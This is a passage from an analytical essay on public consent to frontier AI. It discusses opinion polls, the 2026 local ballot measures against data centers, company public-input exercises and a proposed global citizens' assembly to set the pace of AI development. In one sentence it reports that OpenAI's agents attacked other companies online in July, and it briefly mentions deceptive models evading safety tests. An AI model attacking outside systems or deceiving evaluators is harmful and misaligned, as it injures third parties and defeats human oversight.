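Most respondents had also just read a paragraph explaining what superhuman AI is. According to the paragraph, many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". The paragraph is fairly balanced, and without it many answers would mean little. Even so, the answers are first reactions to a new idea, based on much less understanding than a surgeon should make sure a patient has before consenting to an operation.

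People who are concerned about AI may also give other issues, such as food prices, priority when they vote. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but about half of those were only "somewhat" concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem, which AI Impacts recommended in 2023, is a better measure of priority. People answer it in their own words, and few named AI at that time.

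Claims Journal has since called AI a key issue in the 2026 midterms, but it attributed this largely to data centers and fear for jobs, which are more visible to people than a risk of extinction. Worried voters also have no clear party to support. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one.

### Whether using AI means accepting the risk

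More than a billion people use AI, and a defender of the developers could argue that this matters more than any poll. Disapproving of AI in a survey requires no sacrifice, while people who choose a product give up time or money for it. If they truly thought these companies might kill them, they would presumably stop using their products.

AI use in the United States has risen while acceptance has fallen, although the two should have risen together if use expressed acceptance. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025, while the share who had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026) reports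 that young adults have also taken up AI and become more negative about it.

Individual answers are better evidence than national trends, because the new users and the new pessimists might be different people. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 27% of the people who were "not bought in" to superhuman AI had never used AI tools, so about 73% had. The "not bought in" group made up 64% of adults, so roughly 47% of all American adults had used AI and also opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, about three times the share who supported it.

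Use and approval of AI are somewhat linked. Of those who supported superhuman AI under current conditions, 42% used AI every day. Gallup found in 2025 that fewer than half of AI users (46%) trusted it to make fair and unbiased decisions, but this was higher than the 31% among all adults. Experience may reassure people, or trusting people may be more willing to try AI.

A person can reasonably use a company's product while opposing how it develops the next one, since much of the catastrophic risk comes from stronger models that nobody has released. Customers, like the racing developers, can change little by acting alone, because one canceled subscription makes no difference to a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Their payments together help fund the race, but paying a company does not mean agreeing to what it does with the money.

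Even if using AI counted as tacit consent to its risks, a billion users would mean that only about one in eight people alive had given it.

### What polls can establish about consent

Polls are good evidence against one defense of the developers, that people would agree to the risk if asked. Most Americans polled want slower development or proof of safety first. This doesn't refute every theory of hypothetical consent, because some depend on what people would have reason to accept, not on what they tell pollsters. But it does mean that a company can't simply assume the public supports it.

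Many people seem willing to accept some risk from AI, but on terms that no developer has yet offered them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down rather than stop, and in Bryson Gillette's, 34% would allow even superhuman AI after confirmation that it is safe. Altman recently argued that people should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Austin, who quotes him, objects that the vast majority of people are unwilling to make that trade. But the poll answers are not a flat refusal, and the dispute is largely over terms, which a poll can help to describe.

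In the announcement of the statement, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". He added that the institute had asked and that people found it unacceptable. The institute had polled 2,000 Americans. A well-chosen sample can estimate what 270 million adults think, but it can't act for them, because they never chose the respondents as representatives. The respondents did not think they were making a decision, and no company has to act on their answers.

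For the same reason, a favorable poll would not give developers permission. If an AI cured a common cancer next year and 70% of Americans then told Quinnipiac that companies should go faster, the companies' power over everyone else would still be unchecked. If the 70% later changed their minds, they would have no way to stop the companies. Companies can also spend money to become more popular. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers hearing colleagues there say, "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not let them build it.

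## Local votes on data centers in November 2026

According to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), voters in 10 American states decided 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026 about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Voters chose to limit or oppose data centers in 40 of them. Most of the results had legal force, so people had a rare chance to refuse part of the AI build-out rather than only express disapproval in a poll.

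### What the measures did

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the 41 measures for the election website Ballotpedia:

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, in some places only on large data centers | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month halt to development | 3 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
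| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers that want tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning or another step toward a data center | 6 | Defeated |
| Stricter review of large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

Ohio had 21 of the measures, and the margins were wide. According to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*, about 80% of voters in Wilmington rejected all four of the city's rezoning proposals. Piqua voters banned data centers by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a data center for Meta.

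Towns voted partly because states had not acted. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide halt to data center construction, and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says communities then turned to local ballot measures instead. In Ohio, campaigners now hope to put a state constitutional amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts to voters in 2027, and nine communities there passed local versions in November.

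The 40-out-of-41 result does not represent American towns in general, because a question usually reaches the ballot only in towns where somebody has organized around it. But opposition in Ohio is common outside those towns too. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

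### Trenton, Ohio

In 2025 the city of Trenton changed its zoning to allow data centers in an industrial district. The real estate company Prologis planned a nearly million-square-foot data center there that would draw 250 megawatts, reportedly for Amazon's cloud business. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that the city began approving plans in September 2025 and issued a zoning certificate in December. A neighbor appealed the site plan in April 2026 and lost in June. Prologis says the city kept issuing permits in the meantime.

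A residents' group, Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance, put the question on the ballot. It gathered signatures for a city charter amendment and submitted them on July 8, as Nissley reported in *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). Lorie Blankenship, who runs the group, accused city officials of hiding information and failing to address worries about noise, water use and air pollution. The amendment, Issue 17, bans data centers that need more than 25 megawatts, a tenth of what the Prologis project needs. About 80% of voters approved it.

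The vote blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for a separate Amazon data center, according to Nissley's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). Its effect on the Prologis project is now before a federal court. On November 9 the residents' lawyers demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate, and three days later Prologis sued the city. The company says it has spent more than $42 million and argues that it has vested rights, which allow a developer to finish under the old rules if it has valid permits and has already spent heavily in reliance on them. Construction was continuing on November 16, according to Knobel's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026).

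The timing favors Prologis, because residents submitted their petition almost seven months after the city issued the certificate, and Nissley described their aim in July as stopping more data centers in the future. The city says it will defend against the lawsuit, but the residents doubt it. On November 19 they asked to join the case, arguing that Trenton and Prologis "actually share a common goal", as quoted in Nissley's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026). Their suspicion is understandable, since the city now defending the ban approved the project.

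### Janesville, Wisconsin

Janesville owns the site of a General Motors plant that closed in 2008. In February 2026 its city council was considering a proposal from the developer Viridian Partners for 11 data center buildings on the site, which would use 800 megawatts of power and cost an estimated $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia. Opponents organized as No Janesville Data Center and backed an initiative that requires voters to approve any development plan worth more than $450 million for the site.

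The Janesville data center proposal failed before the election, but the initiative stayed on the ballot and passed with 62.82% of the vote (Schulz, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*, 2026). Cathy Erdman, a volunteer for the initiative, said it would make local government more accountable, after many residents felt the city had been slow to respond to their concerns. Business groups replied that the site already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup and that a referendum would give investors another reason to avoid it. Opponents also paid for at least one billboard.

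Janesville's measure had no approved project to stop, so it raises no question of vested rights. A future developer will know the rule before spending anything, and voters will decide before the city is committed, whereas in Trenton they decided more than a year after the first approvals. The drawback is that the rule covers much more than data centers. A car factory worth $500 million would also need a referendum.

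### The exception in Harwood

Harwood, North Dakota, has about 940 residents. In September 2025 its council rezoned land for a data center that Applied Digital is building and Oracle will use. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, reports that the mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company in July. Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign for the ballot measure, says residents heard of the project about three weeks before construction began. Applied Digital says it holds far more public meetings than the law requires.

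Swartz's group proposed requiring an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve large industrial projects. Voters rejected the measure by 325 to 105. It is doubtful that this was a vote in favor of data centers, as headlines called it. The measure would not have affected the Applied Digital project, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026), and the mayor, who opposed the measure, also rejects the headlines' reading. Supporters blame the defeat on a campaign against the measure, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026). Someone could have voted no because they liked the data center, or because they thought the new rules would burden every other employer.

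### How far fear of AI entered

Voters mostly gave local reasons. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on the grid. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants more openness about data centers, told Schulz that people were also angry that they learned of projects "way after the fact".

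The wording of the measures fits these reasons. Trenton set its limit in megawatts and Janesville in dollars. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. None of these limits depends on what the computers do, so Trenton's would stop a large center that stored photographs but allow a small one that trained AI.

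Some evidence suggests that AI itself mattered. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) cites a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. However, the result combines the two subjects, so a voter worried only about electricity bills would be included in that majority.

Advisory votes in Illinois allow a rough comparison. Joliet's question was about data centers "to power artificial intelligence technology", and nearly 80% voted no. Four townships elsewhere in the state voted on data centers in general, and between 74% and 83% opposed them. Joliet's result falls within that range, though we would expect it to stand out if fear of AI were driving the opposition. But the places differ in other ways, and by November most voters probably connected data centers with AI whether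 or not the question mentioned it.

Local costs may not be the whole explanation either. Kertscher (2026), in *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*, reports that the village of DeForest, Wisconsin, turned down the project even though its developer had offered wider-ranging investments and protections than any other developer. People who refuse generous terms may distrust the developer, dislike AI or want the fields to stay as they are.

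### A local vote and a global risk

Even a voter who is very afraid of AI has good reason to vote based on local effects. Suppose a data center adds slightly to the chance of a catastrophe, and the expected cost to the world is $1 billion. A town of 8,000 people has a millionth of the world's population, so its share is $1,000. If the data center also raises electricity bills by $10 a year for each of the town's 3,000 households, the town pays $30,000 a year. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large under most assumptions.

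Refusing the building also protects the town from only one of these harms. If Trenton keeps out a data center, its residents avoid the noise and the demand on their water. But the developer can still build in another county, train the same model there and offer it to Trenton over the internet. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies online in July, and distance from OpenAI's computers did not protect those companies. Refusal doesn't prevent every local harm either, because a data center in the next town can raise electricity bills for everyone on the same grid.

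A town that refuses a data center is therefore in much the same position as a developer that pauses alone. It gives up tax revenue and jobs, which a neighboring town may take, and the world ends up with about as many data centers either way. A statewide ban would be harder to avoid than a city's, though a company could still build in another state.

The projects are large. Janesville's would have used 800 megawatts, more than 40% of OpenAI's total computing capacity in 2025. But its $8 billion cost is only about 1% of what the five biggest spenders plan to invest in infrastructure in 2026. In Gan's model, even halving the computing power used for research causes a delay of only about four months. Local refusals would slow frontier AI much only if they removed an enormous amount of capacity and it wasn't built elsewhere.

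### Whether refusals delay construction or move it

The November votes are only a month old, so the better evidence comes from comparing them with earlier disputes.

| Place | Decision | What happened to construction |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | Voters banned data centers above 25 megawatts | The Prologis project continued after the vote |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Voters took control of large tax incentives in April 2026 | Oracle's $15 billion campus is still going up |
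| Bethlehem, Pennsylvania | The city tightened its zoning in October 2026 | Planners approved an earlier application under the old rules |
| DeForest, Wisconsin | The village refused a $12 billion project | The developer lost the site |
| Goodhue County, Minnesota | A judge halted a $1 billion Google project over its environmental review | Work due to begin in July went on hold |

Where a project already had permits or a pending application, local votes and new zoning rules hardly slowed it. The clear delay in Minnesota came from a court enforcing environmental law. The builder estimated that the delay could cost about $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. That is around half a percent of the project's price, which would not deter a large technology company.

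Local refusals close sites to later projects. Besides the towns that voted in November, more than 25 in New Jersey had banned data centers by August, according to *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026). Sources disagree about what developers do next. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce warned after the Janesville vote that referendums can cause investment "to move elsewhere". But MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* argues that such measures could substantially affect AI capacity if they succeed.

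Both views could be right at different scales. While most places still accept data centers, a refusal mainly moves the project elsewhere. If refusals spread to whole states, developers will run short of sites with enough power, and some capacity will be delayed or never built. Companies seem to take that possibility seriously. Rogelberg reports that OpenAI is rebranding its data centers and promising benefits to nearby communities.

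### The objection from wider benefits

A data center's noise stays near the site, but what it computes may benefit people all over the world. If each town votes only on the local harms, every town could refuse a data center that would do more good than harm overall. Industry groups make a narrower version of this argument about jobs and investment. In the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026), the association's Lindsey Short said that Ohio "should not slam the door on major technology investment", although she added that the frustration "does not come out of nowhere".

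How much a town's refusal of a data center harms people elsewhere depends on whether the project can move. If it can, they lose little. If it can't, they could lose real benefits, but the refusal could also slow the AI race. Critics therefore can't easily dismiss local votes as futile and also blame them for holding back AI.

Campaigners reply that nobody has offered them a better vote. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after making data centers a central issue, but a Senate election settles dozens of questions at once, while a local measure addresses only one and can bind the authorities. Some places don't allow even a local vote. A Maryland judge ruled that Frederick County residents could not hold a referendum on a data center zone, because under the county's charter an ordinance is not a law that voters can challenge, as Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge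 Rules* reports.

The reply justifies letting towns decide about land, water and noise, which are theirs to protect. It is less convincing as a defense of using those votes to govern AI, because the voters are a tiny and self-selected part of the people at risk. Their bargaining power is also local. More than 87% of voters in Perry, Ohio, chose to make data center developers that accept tax breaks post a bond to back their promises of tax revenue. A village can require such a bond, but it has no practical way to make an AI developer in California test a model before releasing it.

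## Public input exercises and the proposed citizens' assembly

Voters in Trenton could reject a data center, but they had no say over the models it might be used to train. Since 2022, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have consulted the public about the models themselves, in groups ranging from about 1,000 people to nearly 81,000, without promising to follow their views. Two advocates of public participation now want a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to represent a population, to help set the pace of frontier AI development.

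### What companies have asked the public

Meta has held the largest discussions. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to talk about harassment on its virtual reality platform, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore. Meta ran two more forums in 2023 and 2024, both on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Its partner in 2022, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, is known for deliberative polling, in which organizers survey a sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, then survey them again to find out what they think once they know more.

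OpenAI began in 2023 with a grant program, Democratic Inputs to AI, which chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to build a way of consulting the public about how AI should behave. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. Landemore, who advised the program, writes that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

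In August 2025 OpenAI published a more direct exercise, which it called collective alignment. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible chatbot answers, then checked their preferences against the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI reworded some rules and left others unchanged.

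In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to train a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What the company did with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality | Took them as advice |
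| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and data retention | Took them as advice |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, sampled to resemble the population | Rules for a chatbot | Trained a research model and later adopted one principle |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | Ways to consult people about AI behavior | Funded prototypes |
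| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Which chatbot answers are better | Changed some of its published rules |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users who agreed to an interview | How they use AI and what they hope for | Studied users' habits and hopes |

Anthropic's 2025 exercise had the most participants in the table but not the best sample, because everyone in it already used Claude. People who avoid AI because they distrust it had no chance to take part. An AI also interviewed each participant individually, so nobody had to answer another participant's objection.

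### How votes became a model

Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, is the clearest example of public input being used to train a model. Anthropic already trained Claude on a "constitution", a list of principles compiled by its staff. In the experiment, it replaced that list with one from the public and measured the difference.

According to Anthropic's 2023 account, participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. Anthropic and its partner supplied some initial statements, and participants added their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so the average participant voted on only a few dozen.

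Polis also sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, in this case two. In simplified form, it finds statements that both groups support by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. If 70% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If 95% of one group and 45% of the other agree, it scores only 0.43, even though the average is still 70% when the groups are the same size.

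The researchers removed irrelevant and offensive statements, merged similar ones, and reworded the rest as instructions for a model, such as choosing the more balanced and objective response. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behavior more often than bad behavior to avoid.

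Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and a similar one on the company's own. In this method, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers to follow the principles, then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices guide further training.

The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, including age, religion and disability. The bias test uses questions that can't be answered from the given facts, such as which of two people, one old and one young, was struggling with a phone. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model chooses one of them based on a stereotype.

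Landemore takes the result as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. Public input did make the model better in this test, but the improvement came from the principles themselves, and Anthropic's staff would presumably have got the same model if they had written the same list. The public contributed an emphasis that the staff had missed.

The experiment had little effect on the product. Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution behind Claude 3 in 2024. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, which Landemore reports was written by a small internal team with help from a few outside experts and the model itself, without public involvement.

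### Design questions and the question of pace

The subjects in the table don't include whether a company should build more capable models, or how fast. The format of Anthropic's experiment left little room for those questions, because the organizers invited people to help pick rules for a chatbot, and a chatbot can't follow a rule about whether or when its maker should have built it.

An essay on Anthropic's use of the word "constitutional", excerpted in The Living Library, criticizes AI companies in general for being interested in "questions of design, not regulation" and for wanting society to agree on a set of values that they can build into their systems.

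The growth incentive is one explanation for leaving out the question of pace. Acting on a preference for balanced answers costs a company little and may make its product more popular, while acting on a request to delay its next model by a year could cost it billions of dollars. But a company might also leave the question out because one developer can't set the pace of an industry, or because it thinks elected governments should answer it. Those are fair reasons not to let 1,000 people decide the matter, but they don't explain why a company wouldn't ask for their views.

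OpenAI has at least discussed going further. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital affairs minister, that the company was considering how far "decisions regarding AI policy" could involve a broader group of people, according to a transcript published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. In another transcript from the ministry, Tang describes a survey that OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project sent to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Tang's early impression was that nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust its models behind closed doors and that people wanted the company to be more accountable. The survey dealt more directly with power than anything in the table, but it was still far from a question about whether AI development should go ahead.

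In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described public participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials only want to change people's minds. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens have real power only on the top three, from partnership to citizen control. In *The Right to AI* (2025), Mushkani, Berard and colleagues apply the ladder to AI and find that ordinary practice reaches informing or consultation at best. They place public input schemes owned by a private company on the second-lowest of their own four tiers, because the company still decides how to use the answers.

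Collective Constitutional AI does not quite fit the category of consultation, because the public's votes determined much of what went into a model. But Anthropic chose the question, edited the statements and decided that the result would remain a research model, which did not commit the company to anything.

### Landemore and Tang's proposal

Landemore and Tang (2026) published *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* on September 23, eleven days after Amodei called for slower development and several rival executives agreed. They think agreement among executives won't stop the race, because companies are competing with each other within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home, so easing it would take away the companies' best excuse for racing each other.

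Landemore and Tang see both races as stag hunts, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. They think this trust requires a way to verify what everyone is doing and a witness all sides believe, but not a world government.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's, which could provide the verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators' reports could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents "humanity's diversity" and is independent of the frontier laboratories and national governments.

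To see what independence adds, suppose an American and a Chinese developer both promise not to train a model beyond a certain level until it passes a safety test. An evaluator in San Francisco reports that the American company has kept its word. Officials in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether the evaluator wants another contract, or whether the company wrote a test it knew it could pass. A shopkeeper from Peru chosen at random for the assembly has no contract to lose, and it would be hard to bribe or threaten 100 people from dozens of countries without anyone finding out.

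But the shopkeeper can't read a training log. If the American company hid a second training run, she would learn of it only if an inspector found it. An assembly is therefore not much use for detecting cheating. It would be more useful for setting the thresholds, choosing the inspectors and questioning them in public, so that no developer controlled the standard it was judged by. The inspectors would also need to see models before release, so that no developer could race in secret.

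The proposal also needs both governments to want a slowdown if they could trust each other. The essay's account of the stag hunt assumes that "nobody in the party prefers the hare", the small but certain prize of racing ahead alone. Some American officials talk as if they prefer it. Austin quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, as saying, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning." A government that wants to win gains little from a witness who confirms that its rival has slowed down, and might even speed up in response. But officials say such things partly because they expect China to race, and better assurance could change that expectation.

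### How a global lottery could work

Organizers have already tried a global lottery once, to choose the 100 members of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change. A computer picked 100 points on the map, with densely populated places more likely to be picked. Local organizations near each point then recruited several candidates, often by approaching people in the street. A second lottery chose one candidate per point so that the group roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and views on climate change.

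On an assembly of 100, Americans would have about four seats, while India and China would have about 17 or 18 each. That is fair to the people at risk, but a body that is about 96% foreign would be asking the US government, which has the most power over frontier developers, to slow its own industry. Small countries would often have no seats. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's population, so 100 random draws would have a roughly even chance of including no Kenyans.

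A hundred people are also too few to measure opinion precisely. If the world were split evenly on a question, a random group of 100 could easily divide 58 to 42. The argument for an assembly is therefore that people much like everyone else, with no stake in any company, studied the matter and explained their answer, not that their vote reveals what 8 billion people think.

China's members would pose a harder problem, because people who have to go home to an authoritarian country may not feel free to contradict its government. American officials would discount their votes for that reason. Secret ballots would help with the final decision but not with the discussion before it. To a lesser extent, members from any country might feel pressure from neighbors or the press.

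Someone would also have to translate an assembly's vote on pace into a rule that inspectors can check, such as a limit on computing power or a test that a model must pass before the next training run. The choice of rule matters a great deal because, in Gan's model, halving the computing power for research would reduce the pace by far less than half.

Landemore's earlier essay, from August, puts a global assembly at the end of a longer process. The first stage would use ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products to consult hundreds of millions of people within months about what AI should and should never do. Next, people would discuss the resulting draft online, with AI programs moderating. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and the global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

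The two essays differ on who should be in charge. In August Landemore asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to start the process, since no government has comparable reach, and named the United Nations as the natural host for the final assembly. The September proposal requires independence from both laboratories and governments. But the UN is an organization of governments, and a company that hosts a consultation controls the software that summarizes it. Staged handovers, with the companies supplying only the first draft, might solve some of this, although the first draft of a constitution tends to shape the later ones.

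The UN has bodies that could receive an assembly's conclusions. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to attach community assemblies and global deliberation to that work. A permanent global citizens' assembly was also being set up in early 2025, with climate as its first subject, according to *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025). But neither Washington nor Beijing has authorized any of these bodies to make decisions about AI.

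### What happened to earlier assemblies' advice

Citizens' assemblies are no longer rare. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*. Five well-known ones had very different results:

| Assembly | Members | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 160 | A new voting system | 57.7% of voters approved it, short of the 60% the government required |
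| Ireland, 2016–2017 | 99 and a chair | Legal abortion | 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in 2018 |
| France, 2019–2020 | 150 | 149 climate measures | The government adopted some, weakened others and dropped others |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 | A declaration for the UN climate summit | No government had to respond |
| Taiwan, 2024 | About 450 | Rules against fraudulent online advertisements | Parliament passed a law within months |

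Ireland's assembly had a path to a decision from the beginning. Only a referendum can change the Irish constitution, so politicians who wanted to avoid deciding the abortion question themselves could pass it to an assembly and then to the voters. British Columbia also promised a referendum, but set a threshold that its assembly's proposal narrowly missed.

France is the more worrying precedent for AI. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals of the citizens' climate convention "without filter" to parliament, the voters or the regulators. The government's climate bill weakened or omitted many of them, and the convention's members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10. Like a slowdown in AI development, the proposals would have cost industries money and annoyed some voters.

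The Taiwanese assembly is closest to the subject. Fraudsters were using AI to make fake videos of celebrities recommending investments. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, then chose a representative group of about 450 volunteers. They met online in groups of ten, and their requests included making platforms share liability for running such advertisements without verifying who had placed them. Tang, then still the digital minister, had introduced online "alignment assemblies" on the uses, ethics and regulation of AI the year before, as TIME's *Audrey Tang* describes. The scam assembly had an easier task than a global one would, because nearly everyone dislikes fraud and the government that organized the assembly could also propose the law.

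Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression recommended a digital services regulator, an ombudsperson and more transparency about decisions made by algorithms, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A 2024 government bill would have created a regulator and an ombudsperson for online safety, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

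These assemblies are too few and too different for a success rate to mean much. But in the cases where an assembly's advice became law, a government with the power to act had asked for it and found it politically useful. No government has asked for a global assembly on the pace of AI, and the two governments that matter most could each ignore one.

### Arguments over a global assembly

Landemore responds to concerns about the assembly's lack of authority by pointing to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners cite it, and countries that flout it damage their reputations. She also suggests practical penalties for refusing to take part, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favorable deals on chips and computing power.

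Landemore acknowledges that many countries violate the declaration daily. The comparison is less helpful on timing, because the declaration dates from 1948 and gained its influence over decades, while she wants quick action because AI may become radically more powerful within a decade. The penalties are also weak because American companies design most of the advanced chips, so the country best placed to withhold them, the United States, is one of the two that the assembly would be trying to slow down.

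Some critics worry more that governments will find an assembly convenient than that they will ignore it. Mushkani and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for inviting people into a process without giving them any power in it. A developer could sponsor a well-run assembly, adopt its mildest suggestions and tell regulators that the public had been consulted. The obvious protection is to require the sponsor to commit in advance to act on the results, or at least to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date. Even a president's promise can fail, as happened in France, though the promise also made the failure visible.

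Organizers have a great deal of influence over an assembly because they choose the question, the briefing papers and the experts. An assembly that hears mainly from Hinton and Russell may well reach a different conclusion from one that hears mainly from people who expect AI to cure cancer. Trial courts address the same problem by letting each side call its own witnesses, and an assembly could do the same. Selection can also skew the membership, because people who accept an invitation to discuss AI probably care about it more than those who decline. Matching members to the population's views on the subject, as the 2021 Global Assembly did, would partly correct for this.

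AI moderators and summarizers add their own bias. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. Many models' values were more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. If such a model summarized the opinions of a million Nigerians and Indonesians, the summary might be closer to the opinions of a software engineer in California. Landemore suggests having several models check each other and people check the result, but admits that a few laboratories would still control the models.

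A separate worry is whether ordinary people know enough. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews studies in which participants in deliberation learned a good deal about the policy, changed their minds in response to evidence and became more willing to accept results they disliked. These findings are encouraging, but a weekend of briefings won't enable anyone to judge whether a safety test can detect a deceptive model, a question on which specialists disagree.

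It would avoid part of the problem if specialists estimated the probability of a catastrophe and the public decided what probability is acceptable. Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2% chance of extinction doesn't come from his knowledge of computer science, and a bus driver is equally entitled to set a limit. But this arrangement fails when specialists' estimates range from almost zero to more than 50%. The assembly then has to decide whom to believe, or how to act when it can't tell, even though its members know less than the specialists. Legislators have the same disadvantage, and donors may also influence their decisions.

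Deliberation is slow, and Enríquez and colleagues think it has to be, because people need time to understand each other and reconsider. Assemblies usually have 50 to 200 people, they say, because facilitators, venues and payments for participants are expensive. The French convention took about nine months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 two months later, so an assembly of that length could not examine each model before the next one came out.

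*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 essay, proposes that a citizens' assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and that a later assembly review whether they acted legitimately. Officials could then respond within hours under rules that citizens had taken months to write. This would work well for foreseeable choices, such as when a company must stop training, but less well for a danger that nobody on the assembly had imagined.

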